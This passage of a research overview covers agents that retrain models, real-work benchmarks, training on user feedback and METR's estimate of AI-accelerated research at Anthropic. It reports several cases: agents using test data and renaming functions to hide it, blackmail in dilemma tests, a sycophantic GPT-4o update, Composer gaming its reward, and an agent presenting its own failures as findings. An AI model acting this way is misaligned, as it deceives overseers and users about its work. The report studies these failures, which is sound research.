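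People also decide what counts as safe. Shi and colleagues wrote the list of risks that ANCHOR's supervisor looks for, and that list and the supervisor's own training limit how complete its reviews can be. SCOPE doesn't screen its tasks for harmful content. Kwan and colleagues warn that the proposer could turn stereotypes or medical misinformation into training tasks. They recommend adding a filter, but someone would have to decide what it should block.

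## ImproveAnyTask and AutoTrainess: agents that retrain models to raise test scores

In SCOPE and J-Zero, researchers fixed the training method in advance. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) and *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) leave much of the choice of method to an AI agent, a language model that can run commands, write code and search the web. Like a post-training engineer, the agent finds out why a small model fails a test, prepares training data, trains the model and tests it again. The agent itself doesn't change, so in both papers a strong model improves a weak one.

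### One cycle of ImproveAnyTask

The user gives the agent a one-line instruction to improve a model on a named test, such as MATH-500. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For MATH-500, it can see the model's results on a validation set of 75 of the 500 problems, while the other 425 stay hidden from it.

The agent starts by running the model on the validation problems and sorting the errors. Suppose the model fails 30 problems. It reaches the length limit on 12 of them, and on eight its final answer seems to be in the wrong format.

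The agent then tests these suspected causes without training anything. Giving the model more room to write corrects two of the 12 answers, while asking for a different answer format corrects seven of the eight. The agent therefore prioritizes the format problem, although it affects fewer questions. Yao and colleagues added this step because agents often guess the cause wrongly. In one run, an agent noticed that 4% of the outputs hit the length limit and trained the model to write shorter answers, which lowered its accuracy.

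If the test allows some randomness, the agent can also have the model try a failed question up to eight times. Questions the model still gets wrong whatever the agent changes do not raise a problem's priority. The method therefore favours weaknesses that the model can already partly overcome, and may miss the gaps in factual knowledge that SENATOR and RKI look for.

Next the agent looks for training strategies in research papers and its own records, and usually shortlists two or three. It prepares up to 128 sample training examples for each and computes their average gradient g. The strategy's score is

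S = cos(g, g_fix) + min(0, lowest cos(g, g_keep)),

where cos is the gradient similarity that CompassPlay uses. The gradient g_fix comes from corrected answers to the failed questions. There is one g_keep for each type of question that the agent wants to protect, computed from questions the model already gets right. Suppose one strategy has a similarity of 0.40 with the fix but −0.25 with geometry questions the model can solve. It scores 0.15. Another strategy, with 0.30 and −0.05, scores 0.25 and ranks higher because it should do less damage. The agent can overrule the ranking if it records a reason. If every strategy scores zero or less, it moves on to another problem without spending hours on training.

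The agent then prepares the full data set, and can have a larger Qwen model write the answers. Before the main run, it checks five finished examples and trains for a single step to catch faults in the data or the code. After training, it tests the new model on the same validation problems. If the score has risen, the next cycle starts from the new model. Otherwise, the agent goes back to the previous one.

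In a longer run on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the agent's fourth version replaced much of the broad training data with examples aimed at specific errors, and accuracy fell. The agent rejected that version, returned to the third, and added the targeted examples to the broad data instead. The seventh version reached 85.2%, up from 74.5% after the first 24 hours. The eighth, again with a narrower focus, fell to 83.0%.

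### From local fixes to outside methods

AutoTrainess gives its agent written instructions for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. Yu and colleagues based these instructions on human researchers' experience. The agent first tests the untrained model, then makes narrow fixes, each aimed at a weakness in the latest results. It might correct the template that marks where an answer begins, or add examples of a type of question the model often gets wrong.

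The agent's instructions are to search more widely for methods, data sets and training ideas when these fixes stop helping, when it has no clear idea left to test, or when the next gain seems to need outside knowledge. Preferably, what it finds should address a failure it has already diagnosed. Each idea has to go through a full cycle of planning, training and testing. If an idea fails, the agent records the reason and tries the next one.

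Most attempts fail. In one set of runs, the agent trained and tested 111 versions and kept seven improvements. Seven of 31 template changes coincided with an improvement, compared with only 1 of 35 uses of DPO and similar methods. Timing may explain part of the difference, since agents tend to fix the template early, when there is most to gain, and didn't use DPO in the first two hours.

Without such prompting, agents tend to stick with their first approach. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed its data source or training objective from one training run to the next only 9.5% of the time. TrainExplorer gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers and lets it change only one part of the training at a time, so that it can tell what caused a gain. This raised the rate to 37.5%. On the tests that AutoTrainess uses, the score rose from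 31.7 to 39.0 with the same underlying model. In an experiment with one small model, removing the library lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6.

### What the agents achieved

Yao and colleagues compared ImproveAnyTask with Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and FT-Agent, an earlier system for automated training. AutoTrainess compared the same agent with and without the written instructions. Its tests come from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which pairs four untrained models with seven benchmarks.

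| | ImproveAnyTask | AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Qwen3.5-4B, in a base and an instruction-tuned version | Four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters |
| Tasks | 13, including mathematics, coding and questions about images | 7, including mathematics, coding and health advice |
| Budget per model and task | 24 hours on the equivalent of eight H20 GPUs | 10 hours on one H20 GPU |
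| Cycles | At most three | No limit within the 10 hours |
| Average score before | 34.5 base, 46.4 instruction-tuned | 7.5 |
| Strongest baseline | 45.6 and 51.2 (FT-Agent) | 23.2 (GPT-5.4 without the instructions) |
| Average score after | 51.9 and 57.7 | 26.9 |

The two sets of scores come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which system is better. ImproveAnyTask improved the base model on all 13 tasks and the instruction-tuned one on 12. The exception was SuperGPQA, where three attempts failed and the score fell by two points. In the first attempt, the agent trained the model on 70,000 examples, of which fewer than 13,000 were multiple-choice questions like those in the test.

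Some of the large gains probably came from changing how the model answers rather than what it can do. The untrained base model scored 56% on the difficult AIME but only 50% on the much easier MATH-500. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the instruction-tuned model scored 11.5%, less than the base model's 19.6%. By default, Yao and colleagues switched off the mode in which these models reason at length before answering. Training on long solutions may have restored part of that ability, which would help explain why the base model's coding score rose to 61.6%.

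AutoTrainess also started from artificially low scores, because untrained models often give answers that the marking program can't read. Showing them a few examples in the prompt, without any training, raised their average from 7.5 to 18.1. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions and use the right format. The instruction-tuned versions made by the models' own companies average 51.1.

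About nine-tenths of AutoTrainess's lead over its baseline came from two of the seven tests. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, it scored 96.8 against the baseline's 74.0. On GPQA's four-option science questions, it scored 29.2 against 21.7. Guessing would score 25, so at least part of that difference probably came from how the answers were formatted. The companies' own models scored lower on BFCL, at 85.0, but they are meant for general use, whereas AutoTrainess trained a separate model for each test.

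### Which decisions helped

Yao and colleagues removed parts of ImproveAnyTask and ran it on six tasks with the instruction-tuned model, which started at an average of 47.4.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 59.0 |
| Ranks problems by how common they are, not by how many answers the tests recover | 56.9 |
| Chooses a strategy without the gradient score | 56.2 |
| No structured choice of strategy | 53.9 |
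| No structured diagnosis of errors | 51.9 |
| No checks before full training | 49.8 |

The routine checks before training mattered most. Without them, one agent trained on 215,000 examples and didn't notice that some of the answers might be incomplete, and the model ended up worse than it started. The more original ideas, such as the gradient score, each added two or three points on average. There were two runs per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

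In AutoTrainess, too, removing routine engineering lowered the score most. With one of the four models, the full system scored 32.6, but only 20.2 without its training instructions, which prescribe one software package and a standard way to save the result. It scored 24.0 without the testing instructions, 24.1 without planning and logging, and 29.1 without the data instructions. Yet an agent with no special instructions scored 26.7, higher than three of these partial versions. The parts may depend on each other, or scores may simply vary a lot between runs. When Rank and colleagues repeated runs with the same agent, the standard deviation was often about two points, even when scores were averaged over all four models.

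Newer agents may also need less of this guidance. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 27.8 for GPT-5.5 with AutoTrainess, compared with an official score of 27.2 without its instructions. Their run used a weaker GPU, which may hide some of the benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol has since reached 36.2 without such instructions.

Gao and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this work by having it imitate 324 successful sessions in which leading models had trained smaller ones. Its score as an agent rose from 13.1 to 30.0.

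### The test as a map and as a goal

These systems use the same benchmark to find the model's weaknesses and to measure whether the agent has succeeded. Each use makes the other less reliable, because an agent that studies the failures closely can raise the score by teaching the model the material on that particular test.

After each evaluation, AutoTrainess's agent must write a summary that includes 15 random test questions with the right answers and the model's outputs. The agent may use these to diagnose problems but not as training data. Agents sometimes break this kind of rule. Rank and colleagues flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of 84 runs. In one case, it renamed the functions in coding problems from the test, apparently to hide where they came from. In another, it looked up which BFCL questions the model had failed and generated training examples for those failures.

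Rank and colleagues count the BFCL case as contamination. Yet AutoTrainess similarly instructs its agent to use data that target observed failures. For instance, the agent wrote new examples in the style of the test to address weaknesses it had found on health questions. Whether this is cheating depends on how closely the new examples follow the original questions, which is a matter of degree.

### How choosing the best version inflates a score

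A score can also be misleading without any leak. Suppose an agent trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50%. On a test of 100 questions, chance typically moves a score about five points up or down. The best of the 20 will score about 59%, so the agent picks that version and reports its score. On 100 new questions, the same version will score about 50%. If the original model's true accuracy was 45%, the agent has reported a gain of 14 points when the real gain is five.

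A hidden test reveals this because it was not used to choose the version. The inflation is greater on tests with fewer questions. On the AIME, which has 30, the best of the 20 versions would score about 67%. The inflation is smaller when the versions are closely related and tend to fail the same questions.

ImproveAnyTask had its agent choose between versions of the model using about 15% of each benchmark, and took the published scores from the other 85%, which was hidden from the agent. For the AIME, the agent had only five questions to base its choice on, so it may well have picked the wrong version, but lucky answers to those five couldn't raise the published score.

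Yu and colleagues don't describe such a test for AutoTrainess. PostTrainBench's rules forbid training on the benchmark but let agents query it during the run. The final score comes from the same benchmark, so AutoTrainess's scores are probably somewhat too high. Its baseline had the same access, so the comparison should be less affected. TrainExplorer picks the version with the highest score and then tests it three more times on the full benchmark. This reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but not the effect of luck in which questions the benchmark contains.

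### Training on cases like the test

If a hidden test has the same kind of questions as the visible one, a model could do well on both and still get worse at other tasks. Yao and colleagues did not systematically measure how retraining affected the model's general abilities.

Anthropic found a related problem with behaviour rather than skill. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes tests in which Claude faces a fictional dilemma. In one, another system is about to replace Claude, which could blackmail an engineer to prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the AI resisted temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much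 data, it fell to about 1%.

This training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the test no longer detects a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

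The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice that follows Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. This data set was about 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like dilemmas, but it lowered the rate on the original test just as much, and the model also did better in an audit. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate on the original test was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in another experiment.

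Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than showing good behaviour alone. The advice data differed from the test-like data in both setting and reasoning, so the audit result doesn't show how much each difference contributed. It is also uncertain whether the pattern would hold for mathematics or coding. But the experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on one test without improving on a broader check, and neither ImproveAnyTask nor AutoTrainess included a broader check.

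### What people still set

In both systems, people chose the task, the model and the test, and decided what the agents could do. ImproveAnyTask can train only on example answers, not by reinforcement learning. AutoTrainess must use one training package and may not use outside AI services to write training data.

People also set the budget and the stopping rule. ImproveAnyTask stops after three rounds or 24 hours, but its best version on IFEval came only after the researchers had lifted both limits. AutoTrainess's instructions let the agent stop early only if it reaches a target that people have set, so without a target it works until its time runs out. Agents are poor at deciding when to stop. Rank and colleagues let them finish at any point within 10 hours, and some stopped after two or three. When the limit was 20 hours, many still stopped before the tenth.

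Choosing the test may be the hardest of these decisions to hand over to agents. Anthropic, which has also tried using agents for alignment post-training, warns that its evaluations are only proxies for how a model will misbehave in the real world.

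## Epoch AI's tests and the Remote Labor Index: checking models on real work

An agent that retrains a model for one test may teach it little beyond that test, so a rising score is weak evidence that the model has become more useful. For better evidence, two projects test models on work that people were paid to do. The research group Epoch AI uses tasks from its own office, and in November 2026 no model met the group's standard for employees on any of them. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, and that month the best model did at least as well as the freelancer on 41.3% of them.

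### Epoch AI's own work as the test

Most benchmarks consist of tidy tasks with a clear end, because a program has to mark them quickly and often. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that this makes them a poor guide to automation. His main example was GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it, yet AI's effect on the economy was still small, though slow adoption could also explain part of that. In February 2026, Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own work, and they failed all three. He gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of the year.

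Epoch then turned the idea into a larger test. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch marked the results by hand against the requirements it sets for its own staff, and a score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

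The November round included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. However, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

A model that averages 82% can't necessarily do 82% of the job. A report that meets nine of ten requirements but draws the wrong conclusion scores 90%, even though nobody can publish it. Hong and colleagues also point out that the requirements models meet may be the easier ones.

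In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra designed and ran a pilot experiment in October but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed too much into one graphic, while Epoch's designer drew a simple chart. In research, the November models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

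The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for any self-improvement loop in which the model judges itself, as in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models, because a model with this preference would train itself to make more graphics like the one it had already made.

Epoch found a related weakness when it tested whether agents could invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that tried to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a technique that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The test covered only one invention, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of research.

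### Two models with the same index score

The 17-point gap in November is surprising because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A combined score can hide large differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that their predecessors were two points apart on the index, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

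The gap doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better at paid work in general, either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. Anyone choosing between the two models for a job probably has to test both on it.

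### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects in areas such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the website Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for $41 on average. Each project includes the written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took over 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

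An agent gets the brief and the files. A trained evaluator then compares its work with the freelancer's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to a single overall judgment, on which evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. Loops like SCOPE, which turn a short list of criteria into a reward, may likewise reward work that meets every criterion but falls short overall.

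The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Decoder reported a rate of 16% about eight months later. In November 2026, Anthropic announced rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private for testing, so the increase from 2.5% to 41.3% means about 95 successful projects instead of about six.

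Better models probably don't account for all of it. By mid-2026, agents could operate graphical programs directly, had more than 30 professional applications, and could spend up to 24 hours on a project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. This review step uses the generation–verification gap without any training.

### How both results can hold

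Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between 41.3% and zero. Epoch's October round had 11 tasks, and a model with a 41.3% chance of success on each would fail all of them only about one time in 350. The two tests must therefore be measuring different things.

Part of the answer is how Epoch chooses its tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the success rate on the remaining tasks will tend to stay near zero, however much the models improve. The Remote Labor Index keeps its projects, so its success rate can rise as models improve.

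The kind of work also differs. A freelance brief has to tell a stranger what to make, and its files contain what the stranger needs. Epoch's tasks depend more on knowing what the organisation cares about, which a new employee picks up over months. Mazeika and colleagues excluded freelance projects that require talking to people, can't be assessed until later, or produce something their website couldn't display, such as the back end of a web service. The final projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

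The standards also differ. In the index, Fable 5.2 has to match one freelancer's work, while in Epoch's tests it has to meet every requirement for Epoch staff. This difference can change the result, as it did on the data-centre task, where two Claude models met the contractor's standard but not the employee's.

Scores are also much lower when models get credit only for completing whole tasks, rather than for each requirement they meet. The Decoder describes another test, of 91 knowledge-work tasks, in which at least one model got more than half the marks on 60 tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that they could have found only by combining several sources, and people take longer to find those mistakes.

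The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is real, but it measures the share of self-contained projects completed, not the share of jobs or of the money in the index. The average project cost $633, three times the median, so a few large projects make up much of the total value. If agents mostly succeed on the small ones, they could complete 41% of the projects but earn much less than 41% of the fees.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

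People can also look for weak spots by collecting a model's mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with social media posts in which users showed leading models failing at something simple. They sorted the mistakes into 23 basic skills and wrote new questions for each. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong in four tries and a failure would surprise people.

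They then wrote variants of each question with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Four people tried each original question, but not its variants, with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. If at least three of them answered correctly, the question and its variants stayed in the collection as a group. A check for unclear wording and wrong reference answers then removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups. The final test has 136 groups of four questions, or 544 questions in total.

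The five best of 18 newer models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models did this for 85.8% of the groups on average. The weakest of the 12 models in their main comparison did so for only 18.6%, although it solved almost every group at least once.

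The two figures for the best models also show that their mistakes cluster. If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the models must get most groups right nearly every time, and a few groups must cause most of the errors. This gives anyone trying to repair a model a definite area to work on. Failures of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, though 58% of the questions include a picture. Longer reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. A loop like R-Zero, in which a model writes itself mathematics problems in text, would never encounter these visual failures.

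The comparison with people is weaker than the test's name suggests. On the 136 original questions that stayed in the test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try. All four people were right on 86 of those questions. Since nobody answered the same question more than once, the study can't show whether a person would be more consistent than a model.

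### Learning from users

Kelly and colleagues learned about these failures from users who happened to post them. A company that runs a popular assistant can gather such information all the time and train on it. For example, a user may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, a programmer may keep or delete the model's code, and an order may go through or the customer may come back with the same complaint. Each of these can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in place of a verifier.

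| Signal | How soon it arrives | Main cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Usually seconds | Building the test, then compute | Misses whatever the test leaves out |
| User rating | Minutes, from the few who rate | Little for each rating | Favours pleasant answers |
| Accepted edit | Seconds to days | A product with many users | Favours changes that look right |
| Completed task | Hours to months | Following up the result | Favours easy tasks |

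Automatic checks are much faster than user feedback. In AZR, Python can test a solver's answer thousands of times while one programmer reads a suggestion. Automatic checks also give the same result each time, whereas a user's rating may depend on mood or on how long the answer took. But users can give feedback on tasks that no program can mark, and their feedback comes from the tasks they actually bring, so nobody has to guess those tasks in advance.

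The main weakness of user ratings is that people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily judge the reply. Suppose 100 people ask how to store basil, the model tells them all to put it in the fridge, and 90 give this clear reply a good rating. The leaves turn black days later, when hardly anyone goes back to change a rating. Training on these ratings would make the model more likely to repeat the bad advice. A completed task is better evidence, but whether someone completes it can depend on many things besides the model. For example, a customer who stops complaining may have got a refund or given up.

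User feedback is also human supervision, even though nobody asks the users to label anything. A company that trains on it has moved the work from paid raters to customers.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Ratings can make a model too eager to please, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

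OpenAI explained the failure in May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it had done well in automatic tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide the release specifically measured flattery.

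This is reward hacking with users' approval as the reward. Testing on more users might not have helped, because the users in the trial liked agreeable answers just as the users whose ratings had trained the model did. The testers who objected were judging the model's character rather than whether they enjoyed one reply.

### Training on live use in 2026

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses a faster version of this loop for its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describes how the company turns users' reactions to the current model into rewards, updates the model, runs it through automatic tests and releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day. Training on live use also avoids the need to simulate users, whose behavior is harder to imitate than the computers they work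 on, which developers can simulate fairly well.

Composer soon found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded cases in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to give one when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because nobody could reject code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making far fewer edits and changed the reward again.

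These tricks resemble those of the proposer in SGS, which wrote long "or" statements until people changed the instructions. Real users made the cheating easier to notice, since customers can see when a coding assistant stops writing code, but they didn't prevent it. Cursor ran its automatic tests last in the cycle, to guard against a version that pleased users but had become worse at programming. Live use and automatic tests can each catch some flaws that the other misses, though a flaw that both miss would still get through.

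### Why real tests need time and people

Ho's three tasks from February show what a score leaves out. In one, he had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article from data he supplied, then gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The draft improved, but it still had so many small errors that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch. Whether a flawed draft saves time depends on how long it takes to fix, and Ho could judge that because he would have to fix it himself.

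In another, ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into the newsletter service Substack. It transferred the main text correctly but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers. Invented footnotes would lower a benchmark score, but here Ho also had to watch the agent and be ready to stop it. That supervision takes time even when nothing goes wrong.

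Work like this is slow to assess. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index have to open 3D models, videos and drawings and compare them with a professional's versions. Mazeika and colleagues judged in 2025 that no automatic system could do this. Models have improved a lot since then, but a model that prefers its own output would be a poor replacement for the evaluators.

Some results also take time to appear, no matter who marks the work. Mazeika and colleagues left out search engine optimisation, for example, because a client has to wait to see whether a website rises in the rankings. It also takes time to see whether software keeps working after its author has moved on. So even the Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the work on the day it arrives.

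## Anthropic's research: how far AI assistance has sped up model development

If AI models help with AI research, a laboratory's own models should improve faster. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, looked for this effect at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Both figures describe people doing research with AI's help, rather than a model training itself as in AZR or R-Zero.

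### What METR saw and what readers can see

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for 11 weeks, from August to October, and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, but didn't try those models itself.

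Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for the 80% figure are missing too. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate, but they have to take METR's word for how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

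Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

These ties might have made METR's findings too favourable to Anthropic, but METR contradicted the company on an important point. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document was less definite. That version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*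 (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thinks these models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How METR estimated the speed-up

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

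METR dated each unreleased model by when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The scores of later unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index also has to put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, and recent progress looks faster if the step from medium to hard tasks is larger on that scale. Under other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies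 may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The benchmark figures alone are therefore compatible with a slight speed-up or a near tripling. METR's overall judgment of "around twice" also draws on the redacted evidence. Most but not all of the team agreed with it, and METR says a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. A slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

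All these figures also apply only to tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program or model can grade. High scores on such tasks didn't fully carry over to Epoch AI's office work, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work.

### What 80% of the acceleration means

If Anthropic's earlier pace is 1 and its current pace is 2, the acceleration is 1. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.8, so the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2. AI therefore accounts for 40% of current progress (0.8 out of 2) and makes the whole process about 1.67 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2).

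The result depends heavily on the size of the speed-up, even if the 80% is exactly right.

| Current pace (earlier pace = 1) | Extra pace due to AI | Pace without it | AI's share of all current progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 53% |

Two years' progress in one year means 12 extra months of progress, and AI probably supplied fewer than 9.6 of them. It would have supplied 9.6 if METR's 80% applied to the whole year, but that estimate refers to the pace in October 2026, and METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

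Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's jump in ability, quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Here too, the company did not disclose the details.

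METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an alternative explanation for the speed-up. The effect of hiring is harder to separate from that of AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it to credit to AI.

Even with perfect data, there would be no single right way to divide the credit, because more researchers and better tools increase each other's effect. If hiring alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its earlier level, and AI alone to 1.67 times, the two together would double it. Taking AI away from today's laboratory would then lower the pace by 0.8, or 80% of the gain, while giving AI to the old laboratory without the new staff would have raised it by 0.67, or 67% of the gain. The earlier pace also included some AI help, because Anthropic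 released Claude Code in February 2025, well before the comparison period ended.

The distinction also affects Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI rather than computing power or other inputs, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Given METR's central figures, that view is reasonable if total progress has to double and AI has to be the main reason. If AI alone has to double the pace, Anthropic has not reached the threshold on those figures, because they put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.67.

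### Why a share of code is not a research speed

Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits when Claude Code launched, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The similarity to METR's figure of about 80% is a coincidence, since METR's figure is a share of an increase in speed rather than a share of code.

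The share of code that Claude writes can't show whether a team works faster. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day, and Claude now writes 80% of its code. If Claude writes 80 of the 100 lines and checking them takes as long as writing them did, the team still produces 100 lines a day. If people still write 100 lines and Claude adds 400, the team produces 500.

*When AI Builds Itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

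Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research this eightfold increase represents. The simplest of his models multiplies coding and other work together, giving each a weight equal to its share of a researcher's time before AI:

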